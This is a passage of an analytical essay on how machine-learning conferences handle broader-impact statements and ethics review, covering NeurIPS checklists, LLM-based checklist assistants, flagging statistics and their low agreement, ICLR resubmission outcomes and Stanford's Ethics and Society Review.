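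A checklist mostly records whether the authors discussed harm. The discussion itself can be anywhere in the paper, which Ashurst and colleagues warned in 2021 would make it harder to track. Counting "Yes" answers on broader impacts would also miss differences like the one between two papers with NeurIPS checklists. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) justifies its "Yes" by saying that the work is mostly theoretical and raises no societal or ethical concern, which is an argument for "N/A". *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to assess whether research can be reproduced, also answers "Yes" but raises a specific concern about what automation may do to the social contract behind peer review.

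Critics of checklists usually object that they encourage box-ticking. Barnett and colleagues argue that a long checklist makes researchers see ethics as bureaucracy, and they want NeurIPS to reconsider its decision to drop the separate statement. They also say the checklist doesn't reach a paper's readers. This is an exaggeration, because NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper, although readers have to go past the references and appendices to find it.

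Some evidence supports the objection. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 anonymous submissions to language-processing conferences. Some authors had given the same answer to every checklist question, and papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This doesn't prove that reviewers reward "yes" answers, because careful researchers may simply write better papers, but an author who hears of the correlation has a reason to tick "yes". However, ACL Rolling Review warns that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Reviewers can also raise a badly completed checklist with the action editor, but ACL Rolling Review's flagging guidelines say that such a checklist does not justify a full ethics review.

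I doubt that going back to free text would cure this, though, because authors wrote formulas in prose as well.

Some NeurIPS authors in 2020 met the requirement by using the sentence the conference had supplied for work without foreseeable consequences, without giving a reason. Others added a last-minute caveat that could apply to thousands of papers, for example, that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses.

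Defenders of checklists can make a more modest case. ACL Rolling Review describes its checklist as a point of reflection for authors to look at early in a project, and as a set of answers to reviewers' usual questions. Even a hurried author who writes that a dataset's licence could not be found has told the reviewer something useful. There is also some evidence that authors revise their answers when those answers are checked.

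### Language models as checkers

The evidence comes from a trial at NeurIPS 2024, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Before the conference deadline, volunteers could submit a paper to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, the model compared the authors' answer and justification with the text of the paper and suggested improvements. Reviewers did not see the results.

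The assistant processed 234 submissions, including repeats. Of the 63 participants who completed surveys before and after using it, 70 percent found it useful and 70 percent planned to change something. Authors submitted 40 papers twice, and in 22 of these they changed at least one answer. Three changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "Yes". Over half of the rewritten justifications were more than twice as long as the originals.

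The participants were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes. The comparison also covered the checklists, and a longer justification there does not necessarily mean a better discussion in the paper.

The assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and 12 or more in over half of them, so a warning did little to separate careless authors from careful ones. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. When the researchers ran the same papers through the assistant repeatedly, the question on the Code of Ethics was the only one whose scores varied about as much between runs as between papers.

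The assistant could also read only text, so it ignored figures, tables and links, and in very long papers it stopped after 15,000 words. It could not check whether a statement about consent or pay was true. Goldberg and colleagues had another language model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model invented a description of the hardware in one case and a placeholder address for the code in another, and the assistant accepted both.

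Language models have improved greatly since then, and newer systems can run an author's code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, tested one on 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors filled in a checklist on how to reproduce each experimental table and figure, and an AI agent compared their answers with the code and, where feasible, ran it. Of 133 results, 48 passed the initial check. Most of the 85 failures had an acceptable explanation, such as a computation too long to repeat. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors, who repaired or explained all 20, although the agent could not fully reproduce some of the results.

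This audit is a much stronger check than comparing a checklist with the text of a paper, and an unresolved issue kept a paper out of the proceedings. But it covered reproducibility, and the agent did not assess what the authors had written about harm. The audit also relied on the authors where they could not share their data. Under its rules, privacy restrictions on a dataset were not in themselves a reason to ask for changes.

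## Who is responsible for distant consequences, and can they be foreseen?

No one can check a forecast of harm at submission the way they can check a paper's results by rerunning its code, because the harm may come years later, and only if other people build on the work. NeurIPS acknowledged this difficulty in its 2023 guidelines for reviewers. Most papers present general-purpose methods, while ethical concerns are easier to see in applications. The effects also tend to come from the combined progress of many papers, so they are hard to trace to any one paper.

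Suppose a laboratory publishes a method for recognizing people by the way they walk, and four years later a government uses it to identify masked protesters. The researchers could probably have foreseen this, since the method's purpose is to identify people at a distance. It is less clear whether they could have prevented it, because even if they had withheld the trained model, a competent team could have rebuilt it from the paper. What they owe the protesters for a government's decision is a separate moral question, although it is hard to blame people for a harm they could neither foresee nor prevent.

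Authors sometimes have some control over the consequences of their work. NeurIPS advises them to replace a harmful application if it is incidental to the paper, for example by testing a classifier on birds instead of ethnic groups. Authors who publish a new way to attack AI systems should also offer defences. If the contribution is inseparable from a questionable use, such as reconstructing a face from a speech recording, authors should ask whether the scientific merit outweighs the harm.

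The usual vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, trace it to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated consequences". Most researchers now speak of unintended consequences, which include effects that people foresaw but did not want. Critics of the newer term argue that it helps people disown results they could easily have predicted. The government's use of the walking study was unintended, but the researchers could reasonably have foreseen it.

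### How authors and ethics reviewers assigned responsibility

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied how authors at NeurIPS 2021 handled these questions. The conference encouraged a discussion of negative impacts but did not require one. The researchers searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9 percent. They then read a random sample of 231 for signs of agency (authors seemed to believe they could identify or reduce harm) and responsibility (authors took on that task).

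In 33 statements, the authors wrote about malicious users, and in 41 they warned against using the work in the wrong setting or for the wrong task. In another 18, they said that theoretical work has no societal impact. Many authors left the problem to others. Some told practitioners to take care, with little further guidance, and some deferred to future research. One team warned that its algorithm could help people identify minorities and discriminate against them. The team added that it "should be ensured" that nobody could use the method for harm, but did not say who would ensure this.

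Liu and colleagues interpret the passages on malicious users as a sign that authors felt powerless. This seems harsh, because the conference asks authors to consider misuse, and someone who describes the danger of deepfakes may have thought about it carefully. The figures on remedies are stronger evidence of powerlessness. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 26 statements and put one into practice in only five. One of these five teams cited its own faster algorithm as a remedy for the environmental harm of training large models. Liu and colleagues also suspect that writing such statements may strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. That is possible, but finished statements cannot show whether writing them changed anyone's beliefs.

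The researchers also read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, remained private, so most of the public reviews are of papers the conference accepted. The reviewers usually asked for more discussion rather than different research. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem in 49 reviews and reducing harm in 26. They suggested adding material in 64 reviews and removing some in six. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" two ethical concerns but should explain how these affected the value of their model.

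Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they expressed some willingness to adopt the suggestions. In 15 replies they also mentioned benefits of the work, and in 12 they narrowed the situations it was meant for. One team hoped that other researchers would use its model but did not want anyone to use it in a product.

Ethics reviewers disagreed about how much responsibility authors bear for problems that their whole field shares. One reviewer excused a paper's use of JFT-300M and JFT-3B, two image datasets that Google keeps internal, because the datasets were reasonably well established. This reviewer wrote that the question of their use "should not be assigned to a single set of ...". Another reviewer was less forgiving when authors admitted that their method needed a lot of data but added that every other approach did too. If every team may leave such problems to the field,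 nobody has to address them, even though one team can't reform a field alone. This matters most for proprietary datasets, because authors inside the company may be the only researchers who can look at the data.

### Why researchers seldom act

Interviews by Do and colleagues help explain why so few authors proposed remedies. The team spoke to 20 computer scientists from ten North American research universities. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. All worked on applied research, and nine had released a system to the public.

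All 20 researchers thought that they and their peers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work cause some. Yet none looked for such consequences proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the matter, and four said they spent none. They usually reacted to events. One researcher changed topics after reading comments about her project on Reddit. Another released a demonstration that she expected few people to try, and the public tested it with more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Her team then issued a disclaimer.

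The researchers blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of an established method. Some relied on their IRB, which under the Common Rule should not consider long-range effects. Some believed that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too far from a product to matter. Several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared their students, and several students relied on their professors to spot problems.

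Researchers could sometimes have foreseen how their work would be used from who funded it. One participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. He had not anticipated this, but he accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Three researchers had dropped a project or an idea, one of them because an adviser saw harmful uses for it at the start. Researchers had less control after publication. Two who discovered problems late found that they could not update their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

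Twenty interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and people who prove theorems might have answered differently.

### What can a conference fairly ask of authors?

Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to discuss all reasonable impacts of their work. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) ask for more. Their framework, developed partly through a British research project on geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate), has four dimensions: anticipation (asking what might happen), reflexivity (researchers examining their own assumptions), inclusion (bringing in people from outside the project) and responsiveness (changing course in light of what everyone has learned). An impact statement mainly serves anticipation. Critics can fairly reply that researchers can change little once a paper is finished, but this is a reason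 to ask them about impacts earlier.

Other critics doubt that computer scientists can do this well at any stage. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to asking ethicists whether there is a computationally feasible way to implement fairness. Bad statements can mislead readers, give them a false sense of security and make ethics look like something an author can settle in a paragraph. Authors in companies may also have reasons to mention only minor risks. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list any potential impacts on health, the environment and society. Most wrote about relatively small risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. The applicants later said they had felt "out of their depth".

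In the same pilot, the applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which suggests that such specialists can help researchers foresee distant consequences. Authors also know better than most outsiders how their method fails, and they can limit speculation by describing how a harm would come about. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) introduces a test of advice from language models, and its checklist includes the warning that training a model to do well on the test could suppress appropriate empathy. Other researchers could check that with an experiment.

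Theorists have a better case for an exemption. Some authors studied by Nanayakkara and colleagues argued that consequences are hard to discuss because they depend on the application, which is true of a general convergence theorem. But mathematical work can also have an obvious use. One NeurIPS 2021 paper was about learning a simple neural network by querying it, which is close to copying someone else's model. Its authors told their ethics reviewers that they completely agreed about the dangers and would discuss them in the final version.

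The remaining position is that responsibility belongs to deployers and regulators. A hospital that deploys a diagnostic model knows its patients and can test the model on their records, and a regulator can ban a product, which a conference cannot do. But responsibility can be shared. The hospital depends on the authors to report the failures they know about, and telling it to use the model "with care" doesn't help much. Regulation also tends to arrive long after a disruptive technology, which Prunkl and colleagues call the pacing problem. It seems fair to expect authors to disclose foreseeable failures and to choose a safer design or dataset when this places little burden on them, but unfair to hold them responsible for everything others later do with the work.

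### The Collingridge dilemma

Slow procedures are one reason regulators act late. Another is the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet tell what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, many people depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues similarly that evidence gathered after an AI system's release comes too late to guide its development.

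Suppose a team has just finished collecting an image dataset. It could delete a set of degrading labels in a few minutes, but it doesn't know that a company will one day use the images to train hiring software. Five years later, rejected applicants can point to the harm. The team can take the dataset offline, but it can't recall existing copies or models already trained on it.

The dilemma is less severe for the many papers that improve on existing work. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) recommends starting with similar earlier research and its effects, then asking whether the new work would differ. Researchers who make a face-recognition program slightly more accurate can read about how police forces have used earlier programs instead of having to imagine the uses. Liu and colleagues found authors excusing their papers by saying that the whole subfield had the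 same problems, but those known problems are also the best available guide to what the new work may do.

### Tools for anticipating harm

Researchers have tried to make foresight more systematic. In stakeholder mapping, a team lists everyone a system may affect, including people who never use it, such as a job applicant's family. In scenario writing, the team describes a future in which people use the technology and looks for what goes wrong.

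*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods in a program of the same name, short for Anticipating Harms of AI. The user describes a planned system and chooses some errors to consider, such as wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. A language model suggests the stakeholders, and the program makes a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each error. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story ("imagine you are" the applicant), which paid online workers and GPT-3 complete with a possible harm.

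The researchers tried AHA! on five systems, including ones for hiring, lending and diagnosis, and collected 4,113 harms. The 98 workers and GPT-3 produced similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so combining them gave a more varied list. Nine professionals in responsible AI said they found harms they would have missed on their own. They also pointed out that AHA! can replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. The list averaged more than 800 harms per system, far too many for an author with a deadline to weigh.

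In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) started from harms that journalists had already reported. Their program, also called BLIP, searches technology magazines for articles on the undesirable consequences of technology and uses a language model to summarize them. The researchers checked 50 summaries and judged 42 accurate. In their main test, nine computer scientists listed such consequences in their own field, first from memory, then with an online search and finally with BLIP.

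| Step, always in this order | New consequences, on average | Minutes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.11 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.2 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 10.5 |

The result for BLIP is impressive in one way, since the participants had already used up their own ideas and their search results. But they also spent longer on BLIP, and no comparison group kept searching instead. Pang and colleagues counted distinct, realistic consequences, and a catalogue of harms will naturally supply plenty of those. In a second test, six researchers looked for consequences relevant to their current projects, and all found several, in less than 15 minutes on average.

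Language models now make it easy to list plausible harms. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) reports tests in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, suggested negative impacts of about the same quality as those from the much larger GPT-4. The suggestions were generally plausible but a little abstract. *RiskLens* (2026) briefly describes two other tools that help users decide which harms deserve attention. Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building, and ExploreGen sorts possible uses by the risk categories of the EU AI Act.

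### Have the predictions come true?

These tests measure whether a list of harms is long, varied or plausible, but not whether the harms occurred. No study appears to have checked, paper by paper, which predictions in a set of impact statements came true. The NeurIPS statements from 2020 are old enough for such a study, but so few of them mentioned a timeframe that it would be hard to say when a prediction had failed. A good warning may also prevent the harm it describes. Merton called such predictions self-defeating, and a simple scoring system would wrongly count them as errors.

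The closest substitute is a comparison of broad categories. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85 percent contained no real information, mostly because developers had left the template unchanged. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, including many duplicates. The researchers compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

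| Category | Share of developers' warnings | Share of researchers' warnings | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers' warnings were mostly about bias and toxic content (44 percent) and technical failures (37 percent). These categories account for 27 and 24 percent of the incidents, so the developers were worried about real problems. The largest gap in their warnings was malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation.

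The table does not measure accuracy. When a risk appears in many frameworks, many researchers consider it important, but they don't necessarily expect it to happen often. The incident data also have a reporting bias, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges. Journalists can report a deepfake scam the next day, while a slow decline in the quality of jobs may never be recorded as an incident. Rao and colleagues therefore don't treat researchers' attention to social and economic harm as misplaced. Some of the agreement also comes from hindsight, because the database contains incidents that happened years before developers wrote many of the model cards.

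## Does ethics review catch problems and change the research?

An ethics reviewer normally reads a paper only if someone flags it, usually a technical reviewer who has other papers to read and may know little about consent or copyright. NeurIPS has published enough figures to show how well this works, starting with 2021, the first year it ran ethics review at full scale.

### The 265 flags at NeurIPS 2021

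*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent, for ethical concerns. Almost every paper had at least three reviewers, yet for 97 percent of the flagged papers only one reviewer had raised a concern. The most common concerns were harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity, such as plagiarism (47). Discrimination and bias came up in 34 papers. The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, of whom 92 could judge questions of bias but only 13 had legal expertise.

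Many flags were false alarms. Two ethics reviewers read each of 202 papers. Both found no ethical issue in about 35 percent of them, and only one found an issue in another 26 percent. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers for poorly presented results. Others had reported plagiarism, which the organisers had put on the form by mistake, since it was a matter for the program chairs.

For about 35 percent of the papers, the ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether the authors had acknowledged the problem. The section numbers in the authors' checklists weren't enough to settle this, so reviewers often had to read the whole paper, with little time to do it.

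The conference accepted eight papers on the condition that they be changed, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds, because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. Sixteen percent of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. The flags may not have caused the difference, since some reviewers flagged papers they already disliked.

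Authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31 percent), although Bengio and colleagues describe the process as educational. The reply rate was 58 percent among the public reviews that Liu and colleagues studied, but most of those reviews were of accepted papers, whose authors had more reason to answer.

### Would another committee have flagged the same papers?

In the same year, NeurIPS ran an experiment that allowed a direct test. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe how they picked 10 percent of the submissions at random, copied them and gave each copy to a separate committee of reviewers and area chairs. The committees did not know a second copy existed. When authors saw their first reviews, 882 of these papers were still under consideration.

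| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three papers, and random flagging would produce an overlap at least that large less than 2 percent of the time. So the committees were responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did not flag it about 87 percent of the time.

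The share of papers on which they agreed is a misleading guide here. They made the same choice on 843 papers, or 95.6 percent, mainly because both flagged so few. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The chance rate is the probability that both flag a paper plus the probability that neither does:

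*p*ₑ = (23/882 × 22/882) + (859/882 × 860/882) ≈ 0.950.

Kappa is therefore (0.956 − 0.950) / (1 − 0.950), or about 0.11 when calculated from the unrounded figures. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on three papers. Kappa would be 0.07 with one fewer shared flag and 0.16 with one more, but all of these values indicate poor agreement.

The same committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, which Beygelzimer and colleagues treat as evidence of a very noisy process. Kappa for those decisions is about 0.34, three times the kappa for flagging papers for ethics review. The published percentages imply a kappa of roughly 0.49 for ethics reviewers' judgments on whether a flagged paper had an issue. These comparisons are rough because kappa tends to be lower for rare events, but they suggest that the weakest step is the decision to send a paper to an ethics reviewer,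 rather than the reviewer's judgment.

### Papers that no reviewer flagged

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. Some used datasets, such as Tiny Images, that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others dealt with surveillance or with generating faces and voices.

A reviewer could easily miss a withdrawn dataset because she judges a new image classifier mainly by its method and accuracy, and the dataset's name may appear in one line of the experiments section. Even if she notices the name, she has to know that the dataset's creators withdrew it. A computer search needs only a list of withdrawn datasets, and it applies the same list to every paper. Surveillance is harder to overlook, but a reviewer who works on face recognition may see nothing unusual in another paper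 about it.

Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches early and automatically. The organisers searched again in 2022 and published a list of withdrawn datasets that authors and reviewers could consult. But a search finds only problems that somebody has already described. If a paper describes its training data only as "an internal collection of 40 million images", a list of withdrawn datasets will not help. Nobody knows how many problems both the reviewers and the searches missed.

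### Flags since 2021

Reviewers flagged between 4 and 5 percent of NeurIPS submissions in 2022, though two posts give different counts. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, or 500 in all. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112, or 474 in all. The organisers label the later figures preliminary and do not explain the difference. In 2023, reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8 percent.

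False alarms were common in 2022 too. Reviewers flagged 115 of the 419 main-track papers without choosing a category of concern. The ethics chairs reviewed these and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In the dataset track, they found none in 50 of the 81 flagged papers. But the other 31, more than a third of those flagged, had real problems. The chairs rated 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

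Concerns about bias seem to have become more common at NeurIPS. Reviewers flagged discrimination, bias and fairness in 122 of the 395 flagged main-track papers in 2023 (31 percent), compared with 47 of 362 in 2022 (13 percent). The share was about 2.4 times as high in 2023. NeurIPS reports that it nearly tripled, but the organisers divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. Part of the rise comes from a change in the form. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without naming a concern or could answer "I don't know", which accounts for up to 118 papers. Without those papers, the 2022 share for bias would be as high as 19 percent.

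The flag rate in the dataset track fell from 25 to 11 percent, as submissions more than doubled while the number of flags hardly changed (112, then 107). The organisers were also encouraged by this drop and took it as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. They may be right, but reviewers flag so inconsistently that the lower rate could just as well mean they were overlooking more problems.

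Conferences in natural language processing have reduced the false alarms by having specialists screen flags first. At the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics' North American chapter, reviewers flagged 156 papers, including 143 of the 1,797 in the main track. According to NAACL (2021), the ethics chairs asked reviewers who had given no reason to supply one or withdraw the flag, and 113 papers went on to ethics review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) count 391 flagged papers at a larger conference three years later, of which 75 needed a full review. The ethics committee reached a verdict on 56 of these. It found no issues in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four.

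Screening saves ethics reviewers a great deal of work, but it cannot catch problems in a paper that nobody flagged. The workload is growing quickly. At ICLR, flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

### What happened to 446 rejected papers

The ICLR counts come from the first large attempt to find out whether flags change research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed flagged papers after ICLR rejected them or the authors withdrew them. The original reviewers can no longer influence the authors at that point, so any change that survives is more likely to reflect what the authors really think. Such a study is possible only at ICLR among the three largest machine-learning conferences, because ICLR publishes every submission and review.

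The researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched a database of scholarly works for papers with similar titles, authors and abstracts. They narrowed the 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each match alongside the original submission, and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

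For each paper, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted the research as changed only if the authors had altered their methods (such as the data, models or experiments) or procedures (such as consent, oversight or the terms of release).

| What changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
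| Mainly the wording, such as limitations or claims | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83 percent), the authors either did not address the concern or changed only the paper's text. In the other 76 (17 percent), they took steps such as removing identifying details, obtaining consent or ethics board approval, restricting access to data or adding safety tests.

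Nishi and colleagues are right to call the low figure concerning, but the study's coverage limits what we can conclude from it. The study leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Reviewers have the most power over those papers, because the conference can insist on changes before publication. ICLR (2023) describes five papers whose authors had to satisfy the ethics committee before their conditional acceptance became final. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. The 446 papers are only 24 percent of the rejected and withdrawn ones. Some of the rest may have been abandoned, and others may have reappeared in a form that the search did not find.

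A flag does not guarantee an ethics review. In 2023, ICLR's chairs went through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. They gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so some rejected papers probably had only an ethics objection from one technical reviewer.

Nishi and colleagues also did not judge whether the objections were sound. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers dismissed about 35 percent of the flags they examined. If the same share of the 446 ICLR flags were mistaken, and none of those papers needed to change, the proportion of authors who changed their research in response to a valid concern would be about 26 percent instead of 17, which is still a minority.

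Other weaknesses could push the figure in the opposite direction. Authors often improve a paper between submissions, and without a comparison group of unflagged papers, nobody can tell how many of the 76 changes would have happened anyway. Four researchers sorted the papers into categories and met regularly to stay consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. Agreement matters most when deciding whether a paper changed its procedure or only its wording. A new sentence about consent, for example, might describe something the authors had done all along.

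In the public NeurIPS reviews that Liu and colleagues read, ethics reviewers mostly asked for more discussion. An author who adds a paragraph on misuse may therefore have done what the reviewer wanted, so it seems harsh to treat every change of wording as a failure.

### What authors conceded and then dropped

To learn why authors made so few changes, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. They report that authors often made concessions in the rebuttal, when reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version. They do not say how many of the 25 papers this happened with. For most of the 25, only one of the three to five reviewers mentioned ethics. Some authors treated the ethical concern as a dispute about the conventions of their field.

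Three of the 25 researchers they invited to an interview accepted. One described their resubmissions as "mostly similar", with another table or more metrics added. A second called peer review "an editorial process" and said their team had cut the part that reviewers disliked and rewritten the introduction. But the team had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, which went beyond a change of presentation. The third compared review to a coin flip. Three researchers cannot represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers, but the NeurIPS experiment showed that review is noisy, and that it is noisier for ethics flags than for acceptance decisions.

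### Should a flag follow a paper to the next conference?

Because reviewers disagree so much, authors who ignore a concern can reasonably hope that nobody will raise it again. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that conferences require authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the objection. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference could look into the concern. Technical reviewers and area chairs would not see the old reviews or scores, or learn where the paper was rejected, so the earlier decision should not prejudice them.

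This rule would make it much harder to escape a valid objection by submitting the paper elsewhere. It would also be hard to enforce, because NeurIPS and ICML usually keep the reviews of rejected papers private and another conference would have to trust authors to report earlier flags. The rule would preserve mistaken objections too. An author whose paper was flagged because a reviewer disliked the graphs would have to explain that flag at every later conference. A fairer rule would carry over only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed.

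Even a flag that stays attached to a paper wherever it appears comes after the team has collected its data and run its experiments. The ethics chairs at NAACL pointed out that if researchers violated people's privacy when gathering data, nothing in an ethics section can remedy it.

The conference's program chairs went further in NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). They argue that a program committee is the wrong body to decide such matters, and that most of the work should go back to IRBs, which can spend months discussing a study with the researchers before it starts. They would leave questions about websites' terms of service to the legal departments at the researchers' institutions.

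They are right about the timing, but IRBs would be a poor substitute for the rest of ethics review because the Common Rule excludes long-range effects from their review. Educating IRBs about AI, as the program chairs suggest, would not change that rule. A company's legal department works for the company, not the people in its data.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review tries to fill the gap between IRBs and conferences. Before research begins, it considers risks to society that an IRB leaves out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The reviewers worked with a Stanford institute that funds AI research, and researchers could not receive their grants until they had completed the review.

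Applicants submit a statement of one to several pages with their grant proposal. They first describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

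The institute first judges the proposals on their merits and forwards only those it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one. The panel has included philosophers, historians, sociologists and doctors as well as computer scientists. Each member gives a private score from 1 to 5 for the level of concern and writes comments for the researchers. The panel clears some proposals at once and asks other teams to respond, sometimes more than once. It can recommend that the institute refuse funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

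One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students learning for longer. The panel pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping students might concentrate on those least likely to drop out and neglect poorer students. It also asked whose data the team would use. The researchers promised to test the tutors with diverse groups, to work with experts on fairness in education, and to design them for use with a teacher in the room.

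Another team planned to detect stress at work, and an oppressive employer could use such a system to monitor its staff. The researchers eventually agreed to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper from the project. This promise is weaker, because a company that copied the method could ignore the explanation.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the smaller proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants had often considered data bias themselves, with 18 of the 35 statements discussing whether the data, participants or intended users were representative.

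Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the smaller grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for the latter figure. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One team that studied well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others said it was too early to tell. One said that the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

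Stanford's 58 percent and the 17 percent from ICLR measure different things. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in finished papers, while the Stanford figure is based on what researchers told the people who ran the review about their own plans. Some of these researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have cared about ethics more than most. There was no comparison group, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the researchers would have behaved without the review. The four specific changes are better evidence, because they show that a review at this stage can alter a project in ways that a conference reviewer rarely could.

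By November 2024, the program had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than 67 million dollars, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Bias was the most common risk, present in 80 percent of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61 percent) and worsening inequality (60 percent).

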